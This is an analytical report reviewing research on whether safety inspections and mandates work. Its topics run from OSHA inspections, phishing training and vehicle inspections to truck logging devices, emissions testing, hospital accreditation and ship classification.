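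Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones. They used single-site companies with at least ten workers and matched each inspected company with one from the same industry and region, choosing the closest in size when there were several.

The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that employers have to keep. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order better record-keeping, so an inspection can make injuries appear to rise. Levine (2012), in congressional testimony under the same title, gave an example from the late 1980s, when the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for bad records and the injury rates reported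 by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. An inspection gives an employer no new reason to record compensation claims differently.

Inspected firms later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their claims cost 26 percent less. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

The inspections did no detectable harm to the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the estimates are imprecise, however. The best estimate of the effect on sales was a rise of 0.2 percent, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent.

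Levine estimated that one inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. The calculation begins with average claims of $25,253 a year:

$25,253 × 26% × 5 years ≈ $33,000

He then added two to five dollars of indirect costs, such as lost production, for each dollar of claims. That ratio comes from an insurer's survey of business executives, so it is much less reliable than the claims data. Using the 9.4 percent fall in the number of injuries, instead of the fall in their cost, would reduce the $33,000 to about $12,000. The savings may still be worthwhile, but the larger figures depend heavily on the ratio.

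The study is also a little less random than its title suggests. In its review, the US Department of Labor pointed out that the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its inspections, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms, a few of which may have been on the list. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms to inspect. The department rated the causal evidence "moderate", noting that the two groups had similar injuries and trends beforehand.

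A later study by the same team, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), examined a federal OSHA program that allocated some of its inspections at random. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the program targeted workplaces outside construction with injury rates two to four times the national average. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent, which implies that a typical workplace in the program would otherwise have had about 27. The percentage is much the same as in California, despite the different agency and measure of injury, which makes the California result more convincing.

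Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a visit would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected injuries would have done nearly as well. These estimates come from a statistical model, and nobody has tested them in a trial.

Neither study measures how the possibility of inspection affects firms that are never inspected. That effect could be large, since many employers may obey the rules because an inspector might come. The studies also cannot show whether a particular rule or device was responsible for the results, because a visit may work by forcing a repair, telling the employer something new or making everyone more alert. Levine infers indirectly that most of the rules are not both expensive and useless, because enforcing such rules should have raised costs without reducing injuries,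 and the researchers found the reverse.

Inspections can therefore reduce actual harm. In these American workplaces, inspectors appointed and paid by the government reduced it by roughly a tenth. In Gujarat, private auditors chosen and paid by the factories often gave the regulator false readings, and many of the same firms reported more truthfully under other terms. The trials do not directly compare public with private inspectors, but the Gujarat results suggest that private ones can do the job if the client does not control their income and somebody checks their work.

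### Phishing training at a health system

Organizations also buy training to satisfy regulators and insurers. A common kind covers phishing, in which criminals use emails to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Supplying this training is a multibillion-dollar business. University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* notes that insurers or regulations often require such training without much public evidence that it works. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends that medium and large healthcare organizations train staff every year and send them fake phishing emails every month.

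Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, evaluated phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The organization randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of just under 4,000 and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023, using a platform from the security company Proofpoint. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link was shown training, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email they had fallen for. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

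The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The researchers are confident that the difference is real, and they estimated that trained employees' odds of clicking were 9.5 percent lower. But the wording of the email mattered far more than the training. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a notice about resetting an Outlook password, while 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. For the vacation email, 31.0 percent of the untrained group clicked, compared with 29.9 to 32.0 percent of the trained groups. By the eighth month, 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once.

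The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only employees who clicked saw the training page, about one in ten in a typical campaign. Over half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent overall. The 1.7 points therefore measure the product's effect as organizations use it, not what an attentive person might learn from it.

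Employees who finished an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who left theirs unfinished. But they chose to finish, so they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a page of reading showed no such improvement. Those who completed several reading sessions did worse, but only people who keep clicking are given several sessions.

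The evidence on the yearly course, which the organization bought from KnowBe4, is weaker. Every employee had to take it, so there was no untrained group. The researchers instead compared people who had taken the course recently with people who had taken it long ago, assuming any benefit would fade, and found no meaningful difference. This comparison would not detect a small but permanent benefit. The control group in the randomized trial had also taken the course, so that trial measures only what the fake emails and their training pages add.

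Other randomized trials in real workplaces have also found little or no benefit from phishing training. Caputo and colleagues found no significant effect over three rounds of emails. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. In a later, smaller trial, they found a slight benefit, but an email warning of consequences worked as well as the training. Many of the favorable results come from laboratory studies, whose volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material.

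The San Diego trial measured clicks on a harmless link rather than actual break-ins, and some of those who clicked might have stopped before typing a password. It also did not test whether training makes staff quicker to report suspicious emails, which could protect everyone else. It took place at one organization, although the trials by Caputo's and Lain's teams were in other sectors and used other training materials.

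The researchers did not examine prices or profits, so the trial cannot show whether the vendors earn economic rent. The hospital system's contract with Proofpoint limited what outsiders could learn about the product, because it prevented the researchers from publishing examples of its emails or training pages. Ho and colleagues suggest that an organization with a limited budget may do better to spend it on physical security keys, or on password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. The trial did not compare training with either.

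## Before-and-after comparisons of car and truck mandates

Legislatures almost never assign safety rules at random. A state starts or stops requiring something on a certain date, and researchers then have to estimate what would have happened without the change.

### Finding a comparison

Suppose a state with 100 road deaths a year stops inspecting cars, and deaths fall to 90. It looks as if ending inspections did no harm. But if deaths in similar states that kept inspections fell from 100 to 80 over the same years, the repeal may have cost ten lives:

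Effect = (90 − 100) − (80 − 100) = +10 deaths

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. A fixed-effects regression extends it to many states over many years. It compares each state with its own average and removes changes that affected every state in the same year, such as a recession or a new federal standard. The estimated effect of inspections comes almost entirely from states that adopted or dropped the requirement during those years.

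Both methods depend on other states being a good guide to what the switching state would have done without the change, and neighboring states often aren't. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of other states used as the comparison. The researcher picks the weights so that the mix closely tracks the state's own record before the change, then checks whether the two diverge afterwards.

### New Jersey stops inspecting cars

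In the mid-1970s, 31 American states and the District of Columbia inspected cars for safety, partly because the federal government could withhold highway money from states that refused. Congress weakened that power in 1976, and by 2015 only 16 states still had programs, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Vehicle Safety Inspections* (2015). New Jersey dropped its safety inspections in August 2010. Officials said they had no conclusive evidence that the program worked and expected to save $17 million a year by ending it.

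In *It's No Accident*, Hoagland and Woolley (2018) used the federal record of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2015, in which police can note whether a mechanical fault contributed. They assigned each crash to the states where the vehicles were registered, since a New Jersey car with bad brakes may crash in Pennsylvania.

Their candidates for the mix were 15 states that kept inspections throughout, so that synthetic New Jersey would resemble a New Jersey that had never stopped. For yearly deaths in crashes involving car failure, adjusted for population, the best match was:

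Synthetic New Jersey = 0.414 × Massachusetts + 0.320 × Virginia + 0.261 × Rhode Island + 0.005 × Louisiana

From 2000 to 2009, deaths from car failure in this mix had a correlation of 0.78 with those in New Jersey, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for neighboring Pennsylvania was −0.39, so its deaths tended to fall in years when New Jersey's rose.

After the repeal, New Jersey had slightly fewer deaths from car failure than its synthetic version, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Total road deaths and the share of crashes involving car failure didn't change significantly either. Hoagland and Woolley then repeated the analysis 15 times, each time pretending that a different state had ended its inspections. New Jersey's results fell well within the range of results for those states.

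Because cars take time to wear out, Hoagland and Woolley looked for a delayed effect, but found no growing gap between New Jersey and the comparison states over five years. Excluding New Jersey's neighbors from the comparison group made no real difference. In a more conventional comparison with Pennsylvania, Delaware and New York, ending inspections appeared to reduce deaths from car failure. Hoagland and Woolley attributed this to a poor choice of comparison states, since the result disappeared when they made the group larger or smaller.

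The study makes a large effect unlikely, but it had little chance of detecting a modest one. Police record a mechanical fault in only about 3 percent of fatal crashes nationally. New Jersey had 564 road deaths in 2018, so at that rate about 17 would have involved a recorded fault. If the repeal had raised that number by a third, about six more people would have died each year, an increase that is hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. And with 15 comparison states, New Jersey had about a 6 percent chance of showing the most extreme result of the 16 by luck alone.

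### An estimate for all fifty states

Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities*, reached a different answer. They compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia over more than four decades, counting all deaths in crashes that involved only passenger cars registered in the state where the crash happened. They made three main estimates:

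| Method | Years | Estimated difference in deaths per registered car in states with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects, with more control variables | 1980–2017, with gaps | 5.5% fewer (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 10.6%) |
| Fixed effects, with fewer control variables | 1975–2018 | 2.8% fewer (90% confidence interval 0% to 5.6%) |
| Two-stage least squares | 1975–2018 | About a third fewer |

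The control variables include income, car age, cars per person and the share of crashes involving drunk drivers. The main estimate is 5.5 percent, but its interval ranges from almost zero to a tenth of these deaths.

The third estimate is meant to show that inspections cause the reduction. A state may keep inspections because its voters care about safety, and such voters may also drive more carefully. To separate the two effects, researchers use an "instrument", something that affects whether a state has inspections but affects deaths in no other way. Acharya and colleagues chose the shares of fatal crashes that involved speeding and drunk driving three years earlier. They argued that a state with many such crashes will respond with more policing, lower speed limits and safer junctions, which reduce deaths. But those measures would do so whether or not the state inspects cars, so the shares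 are not a valid instrument. The result is also hard to believe, because inspections can hardly prevent a third of deaths if mechanical faults play a part in a few percent of crashes.

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the 5.5 percent figure. GAO found that police attributed around 2 percent of crashes to a failed component. When federal researchers investigated more than 5,000 crashes closely, they found a failed component in 6.8 percent, though it had not necessarily caused the crash. If the 6.8 percent figure is roughly right for fatal crashes too, inspections would have to prevent about four in five crashes involving a failed component to cut deaths by 5.5 percent. A reduction of 1 or 2 percent is much easier to explain.

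Acharya and colleagues tested the link to faults directly. States with inspections had about 36 percent fewer fatal crashes with a recorded fault, as expected if inspections work. But such crashes were rare (41 states had fewer than 25 in 2018) and the model explained little of the variation, so they concluded that the data could not establish an effect. Even if the estimate is right, only about 3 percent of fatal crashes have a recorded fault, so a 36 percent drop in those would cut total fatal crashes by only about 1 percent. Most of the 5.5 percent reduction would have to come from crashes in which police noticed nothing wrong with the car. Acharya and colleagues think this is plausible, because police at the scene have more urgent tasks than measuring tire tread, and worn tires can matter more on a wet road.

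### Why the results differ

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. A 5.5 percent cut would mean around 30 fewer deaths a year in a state like New Jersey, and a single state's death count may vary too much from year to year to show it. Each team also addressed a real data problem that the other did not. Hoagland and Woolley focused on crashes with recorded car faults because most crashes have nothing to do with the condition of the car, while Acharya and colleagues distrusted those records and counted every death.

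Sixteen of the programs on GAO's list had ended by 2015, ten of them by 1982. A fixed-effects estimate depends on states that started or ended inspections, so the national results also depend a good deal on the cars of the 1970s and 1980s. Hoagland and Woolley cite a 1994 study by the economist Theodore Keeler, who suggested that inspections saved lives until the late 1970s but not afterwards, probably because cars became more reliable. If he was right, an average over the whole period overstates the effect of inspections today.

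Older national comparisons were mostly unfavorable to inspections. Merrell, Poitras and Sutter (1999), whose work GAO reviewed, compared the 50 states from 1981 to 1993 and found that inspections had no significant effect on deaths or injuries. They suggested that drivers may take more risks in a car that has just passed, as in Peltzman's offsetting argument, or may maintain their brakes for their own safety even without inspections. Acharya and colleagues object that the study used federal highway statistics from samples that are reliable for the nation but not for individual states.

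The strongest evidence comes from a Norwegian experiment. As Acharya and colleagues describe it, Fosser (1992) assigned more than 200,000 vehicles to an inspection every year, one inspection in three years, or none. The three groups had about the same crash rates over the three years. All the vehicles were still subject to random roadside checks, so the trial measured what scheduled inspections add to spot checks. A later Norwegian study by Christensen and Elvik (2007) found that inspected cars had fewer defects and that cars with fewer defects crashed less, but it found no direct effect of inspections on crashes. One possible reason is that careless owners both neglect their cars and drive badly, in which case repairing the car would leave most of the crash risk in place.

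GAO compared New Jersey and Oklahoma before and after they ended inspections. In both, crashes involving a failed component stayed at about 2 to 3 percent of the total. GAO warned that this does not prove inspections were useless, because states change their traffic laws and policing over the same years.

State officials were much more confident, and those in all 15 states that GAO interviewed said their programs made vehicles safer. Most of those who offered numbers cited failed inspections. In Pennsylvania, more than 529,000 vehicles failed in 2014 and passed after repairs. Like the MOT failure rate, that figure counts defects rather than crashes.

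Poor inspections may also explain some of the disappointing results. A review for North Carolina's legislature, cited by GAO, found that inspections there took five minutes on average, when a proper one should take 15 to 30. Officials in one state that had ended its program told GAO that stations earned more from other work, and that some mechanics had handed out stickers without inspecting the car properly. Crash comparisons measure the effect of inspections as garages carry them out, so a stricter program might do better than the average.

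### What the inspections cost, and who defends them

Hoagland and Woolley cite a 2009 estimate prepared for Pennsylvania that motorists spend between $260 million and $600 million for every 11 million vehicles inspected. In 2018, 946 people died in Pennsylvania in the kind of crash that Acharya and colleagues counted. If inspections cut such deaths by 5.5 percent, they prevented about 55 that year, at a cost of roughly $5 million to $11 million each. That could be a reasonable price, since federal agencies commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million. At the bottom of the confidence interval, 0.4 percent, inspections prevented about four deaths, at a cost of $70 million or more each. Whether the program is worth having therefore depends on the disputed estimate. These sums leave out injuries, which would improve the case for inspections, and the time drivers spend waiting.

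Garages and parts sellers have an interest in what these comparisons find. In Missouri in 2019, three trade groups for repair shops, parts companies and the tire industry opposed a bill to end inspections, and lawmakers finished their session without passing it, according to CollisionWeek's *safety inspection* coverage. The Auto Care Association, which represents the car-parts trade, hosts a copy of Acharya and colleagues' earlier draft, which had a headline estimate of 2.8 percent rather than the later 5.5 percent. The International Motor Vehicle Inspection Committee (CITA), whose members carry out inspections worldwide, says in *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* that it partially supported the research.

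The Carnegie Mellon work could still be right. The researchers disclosed that their university center takes money from CITA, and they used public crash records that anyone can reanalyze. They also reported the weak result on mechanical faults, which didn't help their case. The funding is a reason to examine the choices that produced the larger number, but the best reasons for doubt are the wide interval and the flawed instrument, which would be just as serious whoever had paid for the study.

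Evidence that garages gain much from inspections is weaker than their lobbying would suggest. Acharya and colleagues report that Poitras and Sutter (2002), using data from 1953 to 1967, found no effect of inspections on the repair industry's revenue. Many extra repairs would probably have raised that revenue, but the data are old and the result covers the whole industry, not stations that specialize in inspections.

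Specialist inspection stations depend on the mandate. Texas ended safety inspections for most private cars on January 1, 2025, but kept emissions tests in 17 counties (Bernier, 2025, *Most Austin-area drivers will still need a vehicle inspection*). One Texas owner whose stations could finish an inspection in nine minutes has closed all of them, and she believes cars will become unsafe (Marketplace, 2025, *do safety inspections make your car safer*). In the same report, Subasish Das, a researcher at Texas State University, said his 2019 study had found no evidence that inspections improved safety, although it covered only fatal crashes. Acharya and colleagues cite the same study in support of inspections because it linked them to fewer complaints about vehicle defects.

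The number of state inspection programs keeps shrinking. The University of Vermont's *Vehicle Inspections* (2026) counted nine states with annual safety inspections, including New Hampshire, which has since ended its program after a lawsuit over the repeal. A bill in New Jersey would bring inspections back. Deminski (2026), a radio host, calls that a terrible idea in an opinion column, *Fifteen years after NJ inspection ended*. If the bill passes, researchers could check whether deaths change when the state resumes inspections.

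### Logging devices in trucks

The United States limits how many hours truck drivers can drive before they must rest, because fatigue raises the risk of a crash. For decades drivers recorded their hours on paper, and the logs were so easy to falsify that people in the trade called them comic books. Since December 2017, most long-distance drivers have had to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving.

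Many large fleets had installed the devices before the rule required them, while most small carriers had not, so the two groups could be compared. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that small carriers obeyed the limits on hours better once the rule took effect. But their crashes did not fall, and inspectors cited their drivers more often for unsafe driving such as speeding.

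A likely explanation is that many drivers are paid by the mile. A driver who could once add an unrecorded hour at the end of the day now has to cover the same distance within the legal limit, and the obvious way to do that is to drive faster. The mandate improved compliance with the limits on hours, but it may have shifted the danger to speeding, which the device was not designed to control. The comparison can't show how the devices affected the large fleets that bought them voluntarily, and those fleets may have benefited more.

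The government let makers of electronic logging devices certify that their own products met the federal requirements. That kept the market open, and with hundreds of devices available, large rents seem unlikely. But it also let vendors compete for customers who wanted a device that was easy to cheat, much as inspectors can compete by being lenient. In *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge 2026), investigators describe manipulated logs, some of which involved cooperation between the device's provider and the trucking company. One trick is to invent a second driver and assign some of the hours to that person.

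In late 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, tightened its approval process for electronic logging devices but did not require an independent test. In November 2026 it removed 133 devices from its approved list, though FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gives the number as 121. Fleets that use a removed device have to replace it by a deadline, so they pay some of the cost of bad certification.

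Security researchers at a trucking association think dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms, according to *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026). If so, banning a faulty device may leave the same fault in others that are still registered.

The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, wants independent certification like Canada's. Lockridge reports that the group's plan has six recommendations, three of which the group thinks the regulator could adopt fairly quickly without new rules. Independent testing would replace self-certification with an audit mandate and create business for testing laboratories. It would probably also raise device prices, since small vendors would have to pay for the test. Its effect on safety would depend on whether honest logs reduce crashes, and the experience of small carriers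 so far is discouraging.

Supporters of tighter rules can cite a study by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of roadside inspectors. It used two years of crash records to compare carriers cited for tampering with electronic logging devices (ELDs) during a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026 with other carriers. The carriers caught tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7 percent higher (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). The Alliance describes this as an association, and a company that fakes its logs may also skimp on brakes and hire worse drivers. The study is therefore better evidence that tampering identifies dangerous carriers than that stopping it would prevent those crashes. The finding could still help inspectors decide which trucks to stop.

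### Stability control, and rules that follow the market

Electronic stability control is a clearer success. Sensors compare where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and when the two differ, the system brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. A 2007 NHTSA rule required it in all new cars and light trucks by the 2012 model year.

The evidence came from comparing vehicles instead of states. Researchers compared crashes in the same models before and after their makers added stability control. To allow for other differences, they also looked at crashes that the system could hardly affect, such as those in which another car was at fault. NHTSA estimated that stability control cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent in cars and by 59 percent in sport utility vehicles, which roll over more easily. Effects this large are far easier to detect than a change of a few percent in all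 deaths, and they appear in the kind of crash that the device should prevent.

NHTSA expected electronic stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. But the agency expected carmakers to fit it to 71 percent of new light vehicles by 2011 without a mandate, so it credited the mandate with saving only about 1,500 to 2,500 lives a year.

Car safety mandates often require technology that many buyers were already choosing, as with rear-view cameras. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), by the administrative law scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how American car regulation changed. At first, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tried to force manufacturers to develop new safety technology. After defeats in court and resistance from the industry, it relied more on recalls, and its new rules mostly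 spread technology that carmakers had already developed and begun to sell.

A rule of this kind is worth much less to suppliers than their total revenue from the mandated device. If 71 percent of vehicles would have had stability control anyway, the mandate added sales on at most the other 29 percent. It also protected suppliers against carmakers later dropping the system to save money.

Deaths may show little sudden fall in the year a car safety mandate takes effect if most of the improvement came earlier, as people bought new cars that already had the technology. The lack of a sudden fall would then be almost no evidence against the technology.

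### Ignition interlocks

An alcohol ignition interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's starter that stops the engine from starting if the driver has been drinking. American states require many people convicted of drunk driving to install one, usually at their own expense, including a monthly fee to the company that leases and services it. Hardly anyone would buy one voluntarily, so almost the whole market depends on the law.

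A review by Elder and colleagues (2011) found that while an interlock was installed, drivers were typically about two thirds less likely to be arrested again for drunk driving than comparable offenders without one. The difference disappeared after the companies removed the devices, so interlocks don't seem to change drivers' habits.

*Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) compared deaths in 18 states that began requiring interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving with deaths in 32 states that had weaker rules, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for national trends. Three years after the stricter laws took effect, the states with them had 4.7 alcohol-related crash deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 15 percent fewer than the 5.5 in the other states. The confidence interval for this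 0.8-death difference runs from 0.1 to 1.5, so the true effect could be small. States that adopted the stricter laws may also have cracked down on drunk driving in other ways at the same time.

Interlock makers lobbied for these laws, and they had more to gain than the makers of stability control, who already had willing customers. Because the protection ends when the device is removed, there is a sound safety argument for requiring offenders to keep it longer, which also benefits the company because it collects a fee for every extra month.

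## Comparisons of inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

Crash records can't show whether disappointing results come from useless inspections or careless inspectors. Researchers can learn more about the inspectors by asking whether stations with many rivals pass more cars, or whether hospitals that pay a private inspector do better than hospitals that the state inspects. Unlike the pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment, these inspectors were not assigned at random, so the groups being compared may differ in other ways.

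### Emissions tests in New York

Most American states that test cars' emissions have private garages do the testing. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) obtained the records of 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010 for *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not attract customers by charging less, but they could do so by passing cars that should have failed.

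Repairs were worth far more to a station than tests. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year, about half of which was gross profit. A client was worth perhaps a hundred times the test fee. Failing the car put some of that money at risk, because owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year.

Stations could also cheat easily by erasing the faults stored in a car's onboard computer. The test reads this computer, which also turns on the "check engine" light. After the faults are erased, the car must be driven a good deal before the computer completes its self-checks. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so erasing the faults worked better on the older cars.

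Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after adjusting for model, age, mileage, area and year. On average, 93 percent of cars passed.

| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
|---|---|
| All stations and cars | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About zero |
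| Stations open for more than a year | +0.07 points |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 points |

New stations responded most to competition, perhaps because they had few regular customers and 40 percent of them closed within a year. Competition had no significant effect on pass rates for luxury cars, probably because their owners rarely shop around. Pass rates also did not rise with the number of nearby rivals at stations that tested only their own organization's fleet, such as those run by utilities and city governments.

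Nearby competition had a small effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that it caused at least 39,000 cars to pass, compared with roughly two million that failed. They equate the resulting pollution to that of a million additional cars, but this assumes that the 39,000 were among the dirtiest 1 percent of cars on the road, and nobody measured their exhaust. The 39,000 figure also excludes cheating unrelated to nearby competition. Earlier studies of tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20 to 50 percent of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently.

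The main weakness is that stations choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency. Stations may cluster where owners maintain their cars better, though that would not easily explain why the effect disappears for cars built from 2001 onwards, when cheating became harder.

State officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the stations in 2010, and that year 66 stations lost their licenses and 109 had them suspended. Stations evidently still had an incentive to be lenient. A higher fee did not seem to help either, since competition had about the same effect on both sides of the boundary between the $11 and $27 zones.

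### Hospitals that choose their accreditor

To be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, American hospitals must show that they meet federal health and safety standards. They can have a state agency inspect them or pay a government-approved private accreditor. About three quarters choose an accreditor, and the Joint Commission has more than 80 percent of that market.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It used records of 4.2 million Medicare admissions and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for the hospital's size, location and type.

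| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant. The difference in medical deaths missed the strict threshold that Lam and colleagues had set because they were testing several outcomes. A news summary by Advisory Board (2018), a health-care research company, quotes Jha, one of the researchers, as worrying that "we've put a lot of faith and resources into accreditation". But the estimated difference in medical deaths ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points in favor of accredited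 hospitals, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

The state-inspected hospitals were also much smaller. Of these, 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34 percent of those the Joint Commission accredited. In the American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), a column defending the Joint Commission, Dr. Pellegrini objected that large teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients and that billing records don't show how sick those patients are. This would make accredited hospitals look worse than they are. Lam and colleagues expected the opposite bias, because hospitals with more money are more likely to seek accreditation. The data can't show which bias is larger.

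Pellegrini also applied the 0.4-point difference to more than three million patients and credited accredited hospitals with 12,000 fewer deaths. But if the groups are too different to compare, that estimate is no more reliable than the finding he was criticizing.

Lam and colleagues compared two kinds of inspector but did not compare inspected hospitals with uninspected ones, so similar death rates could mean that both kinds protect patients or that neither does. According to Lam and colleagues, *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that death rates fell among patients admitted in the week of a surprise visit from the Joint Commission, then returned to their usual level. Staff may be more careful while inspectors are in the building. If so, a short visit every few years would do little for most patients.

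A hospital's choice of accreditor also seems to matter little. DNV, the Joint Commission's main rival, visits hospitals every year, while the Joint Commission visits about every three years. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large Joint Commission hospitals with 97 accredited by DNV and found no significant difference on 23 of 24 measures. Deaths from heart failure were lower at Joint Commission hospitals, but chance alone would produce about one such result in 24. Kayfes compared simple averages without adjusting for other differences between the hospitals.

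Reviews of the wider research are more favorable to accreditation. In the systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, 15 studies found better clinical outcomes, five found no effect and none found overall harm. Some of the favorable studies found fewer deaths in hospitals that complied closely with an accreditor's standards than in hospitals that did not. This is evidence that accreditors measure something related to patients' survival, a link to outcomes that Power doubted in many audits. It doesn't show that accreditation saved lives, because a well-run hospital would probably both comply closely and have fewer deaths.

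### Who checks the hospital accreditors

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has a form of back-check. State inspectors visit a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without seeing its findings. CMS then calculates a disparity rate:

Disparity rate = facilities where the accreditor missed a serious fault ÷ all facilities re-inspected

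In the government's example, reproduced on the federal regulations website CustomsMobile, state inspectors visit 200 facilities and find serious faults at 60, but the accreditor had reported comparable faults at only 22 of those 60. The disparity rate is (60 − 22) ÷ 200, or 19 percent.

The actual rates are much higher. NCHR, a health research and advocacy group, cites CMS figures of 46 percent for hospitals and 57 percent for psychiatric hospitals. By this measure, accreditors missed at least one serious fault at nearly half of the hospitals re-inspected. CMS assumes that the faults were there when the accreditor visited, but some may have appeared later. State inspectors can also make mistakes, and nobody checks their work. Even so, these explanations would have to account for a very large gap.

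CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress* (2025) also shows that accreditors rarely turn hospitals away. In fiscal year 2021, they carried out 1,186 hospital inspections and denied accreditation to 21 hospitals. The Joint Commission carried out 913 of the inspections and issued four of the denials, while DNV carried out 167 and issued 13. DNV may be stricter, or it may attract weaker applicants. CMS reviewed accreditors' reports and found that some had classed serious faults as minor, which would have made the number of denials misleadingly low.

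For years CMS graded accreditors on measures such as whether they sent their letters on time, included the required information and kept a database up to date. From 2017 to 2019 their average scores on most of these measures were above 90 percent. CMS later acknowledged that the measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors judged hospitals. The back-checks covered 119 hospitals in 2019 and none in 2021, when the pandemic had stopped them.

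In June 2026 CMS (2026) announced a stricter rule, which takes effect on June 16, 2027, according to the AHA, the hospitals' trade association. The rule limits the consulting that accreditors often sell to the hospitals they accredit, sometimes just before an inspection. It also makes accreditors publish an improvement plan if they perform badly while government observers watch them. Observers can spot an incompetent inspector, but a lenient one knows they are there, so an unannounced second inspection would be more likely to catch the leniency.

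### Classification societies and port inspections

Ship inspection works similarly. Private organizations called classification societies set technical standards for hulls and machinery, inspect ships and certify those that meet the standards. Insurers and cargo owners generally expect a ship to have this certificate. Many governments also authorize societies, as "recognized organizations," to carry out the safety inspections that international treaties require for ships under their flag. The shipowner chooses the society and pays its fees. An unhappy owner can switch to another society, much as a driver can try another garage.

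Unlike garages, the societies face regular checks from governments that do not depend on them. When a ship enters port, local officials may inspect it, whatever its flag, and if they find serious faults they can detain it until the owner repairs them. Maritime authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate these inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU. In 2025, 4.18 percent of their inspections ended in detention, up from 4.03 percent in 2024, and the authorities banned 19 ships from their ports (Paris MoU 2026). The equivalent rate in the Asia-Pacific region was 3.53 percent, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*.

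The Paris MoU publishes a performance grade for every classification society with at least 60 inspections over three years. IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* reports 31 such societies in 2025. The score, called an excess factor, compares a society's detentions with the number expected from its inspections, and lower scores are better. HANSA, a shipping magazine, lists the American Bureau of Shipping as the best at −1.89, followed by DNV at −1.84. The Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping had the worst score, at 1.64.

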